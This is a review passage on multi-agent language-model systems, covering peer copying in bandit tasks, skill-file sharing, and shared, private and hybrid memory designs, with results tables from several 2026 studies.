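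Copying can reduce a group's reward even when each act of copying is sensible. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave ten agents 25 options with unknown average payoffs. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and payoff before choosing an option. Agents used the same token budget to decide whom to look at and which option to choose. A simple hand-written rule for learning from peers earned about 0.26 more per round than its solo counterpart, so the peers had useful information.

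At equal token use, none of the three language models tested did significantly better with access to peers. Reward per token fell by 30% to 52%, though the drop was statistically clear only for GPT-OSS-20B. In 93% of comparable cases, the options that agents of that model copied were better than anything they had found themselves. Yet groups of these agents earned 21% less in total than solo agents, because their members settled on the same few good options and stopped looking for better ones. Agents of another model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes used up their whole budget deliberating and made a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when working alone.

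Jha and colleagues tried to remove both problems by reserving tokens for the choice and by forcing some independent exploration. Each change fixed the problem it addressed, but neither gave the social groups a reliable advantage.

In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised *skill files* (instructions for doing a task) and could copy each other's files. Groups running one model improved sooner than solo agents, and groups running another used a third fewer tokens, but neither was clearly more accurate at equal cost. For GPT-OSS-120B, the five files in use at the end descended from an average of 1 early revision in groups and 4.8 when agents worked alone.

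Timing mattered here too. The researchers gave each agent four opportunities to look at a peer, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the 49 rounds. GLM-5.3-Flash agents finished 2.4 points higher when the opportunities were spread out. Peers that have just started have little to teach, and about a fifth of the files these agents copied in the early schedule were still the unchanged starting file, compared with 4% in the spread-out one.

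### Shared, private and hybrid memory

Agents that keep notes between tasks can all read and write one *shared memory*, or each can have a *private memory* that no other agent reads. A *hybrid memory* keeps some records private and shares others.

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a store of recorded successful attempts, shared by a population of 34 language models. Each recording is cut into five-step segments. An agent that is unsure what to do describes its task, its recent steps and what it currently sees, and the store returns the recorded steps that followed the most similar situation. This resembles sharing transitions, except that the receiving agent reads the record instead of training on it.

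In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the success rate rose from 47% without the store of recordings to 55% with it. It reached 64% when a second program, trained to predict which recordings would help, chose among the 20 best matches. On WebArena, where agents navigate websites, the store raised success only from 18% to 20%, or two tasks in 88. When the recordings came from other types of ALFWorld task, success was still 60%, so a large part of the transferred knowledge was general. The receiver's gain did not depend significantly on whether the sender was the stronger model, perhaps because the store held only successful attempts, which removes much of the risk from weak senders.

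Kim and colleagues compared their agents with agents that had no memory, so their results show that memory helps, but not that a shared store is better than a private one.

Hao, Long and Zhao (2026), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, argue that sharing everything is harmful, because agents that all consult the same store start to behave alike and lose the specialised roles that made the team useful. In their method, each agent keeps a private store of past work and sometimes generates a new approach instead of consulting it. Another language model judges each stage of the work, and the agent adjusts how often it tries new approaches. They compared this method with three shared-memory designs on mathematics, coding, question answering and household tasks. The table shows the relative improvement in average accuracy over the best shared-memory design.

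| How the team coordinates | Qwen3 models | Gemma 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Partly flexible | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Opportunistic | 23.1% | 6.8% |

The advantage grew as the teams' work became less scripted, which fits the argument that a shared store pulls agents towards one strategy when nothing else keeps their strategies different. But these results measure accuracy, not how alike the agents became. The methods also differ in more than who can read the store. For example, Hao and colleagues' agents record who did which part of a task, and the shared designs organise their records differently. Running the same method with one common store would have isolated the effect of sharing.

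Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* Teams worked through 100 coding tasks with one memory method, and the researchers changed only who could read which records. The score is a running average that combines the quality of the result with the quality of the team's communication.

| Memory | Score |
|---|---|
| Private | 49.43 |
| Shared | 48.62 |
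| None | 48.01 |
| Hybrid | 46.92 |

Private memory scored highest. The hybrid, which kept records of past tasks private but shared the general procedures drawn from them, scored lower than no memory. Wu and colleagues suggest that a procedure learned by an agent that writes code may mislead one that checks it. The differences are too small to settle which arrangement is best, since the test covers one model and one kind of task and no measure of spread is reported. When agents condensed their records into procedures every ten tasks instead of every five, private memory's score fell by 2.6 points, three times the gap between private and shared memory.

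### When other users' experience helps

Agents that serve different people have an additional reason to keep some memories private. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, let such agents share procedures, such as how to complete a booking, while each agent looks up preferences only in its own user's records. To measure what sharing adds, they compare these agents with one that has only private memory.

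The researchers first varied how well each receiving agent's own experience covered the websites it had to use, by dividing the same web-navigation tasks among simulated users in three ways.

| Coverage by the agent's own experience | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 49.6% | 1.30 |
| 98.8% | −0.13 |

Sharing helped only when it gave agents information they lacked. The quality of the source also mattered. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, accuracy fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and by 1.5 with private memory. The drop was smaller with private memory because the private memories in this test covered only other websites and so contained less useful guidance to begin with.

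A larger shared store was not necessarily better. The table shows the average score of agents based on Qwen 3.6-27B on a coding benchmark that requires them to follow each user's rules for code. Store sizes are averages over three test sets.

| Shared store | Entries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent condenses its own notes before merging them | 19 | 69.3 |
| Agents merge lessons directly from raw sessions | 76 | 65.6 |
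| Agents only add entries | 474 | 65.7 |
| No shared store | 0 | 66.4 |

The smallest store scored highest, and the two larger ones scored slightly lower than private memory alone. Size alone can't explain this, because stores of 76 and 474 entries scored almost the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates compete for the five entries an agent can retrieve at a time. In one test set, the best store contained a single entry, so the benefit there can't have come from a wide range of experience.

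By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that success in ALFWorld rose steadily as their store grew from a tenth of its full size to about 87,000 recordings. The difference may arise because their agents search for a situation like the current one, and a larger store is more likely to contain a close match, whereas a general coding procedure needs to appear only once.

Sharing preferences as well as procedures hurt performance more. On the same coding benchmark, agents based on Gemma 4-26B scored 56.2 with private memory, 57.6 when they also shared procedures, and 50.1 when they shared preferences too. Preferences such as naming conventions are specific to a user, much as Q-values are specific to a goal. Some agents applied another user's rules even though the rules were labelled by source and the agents had been instructed not to.
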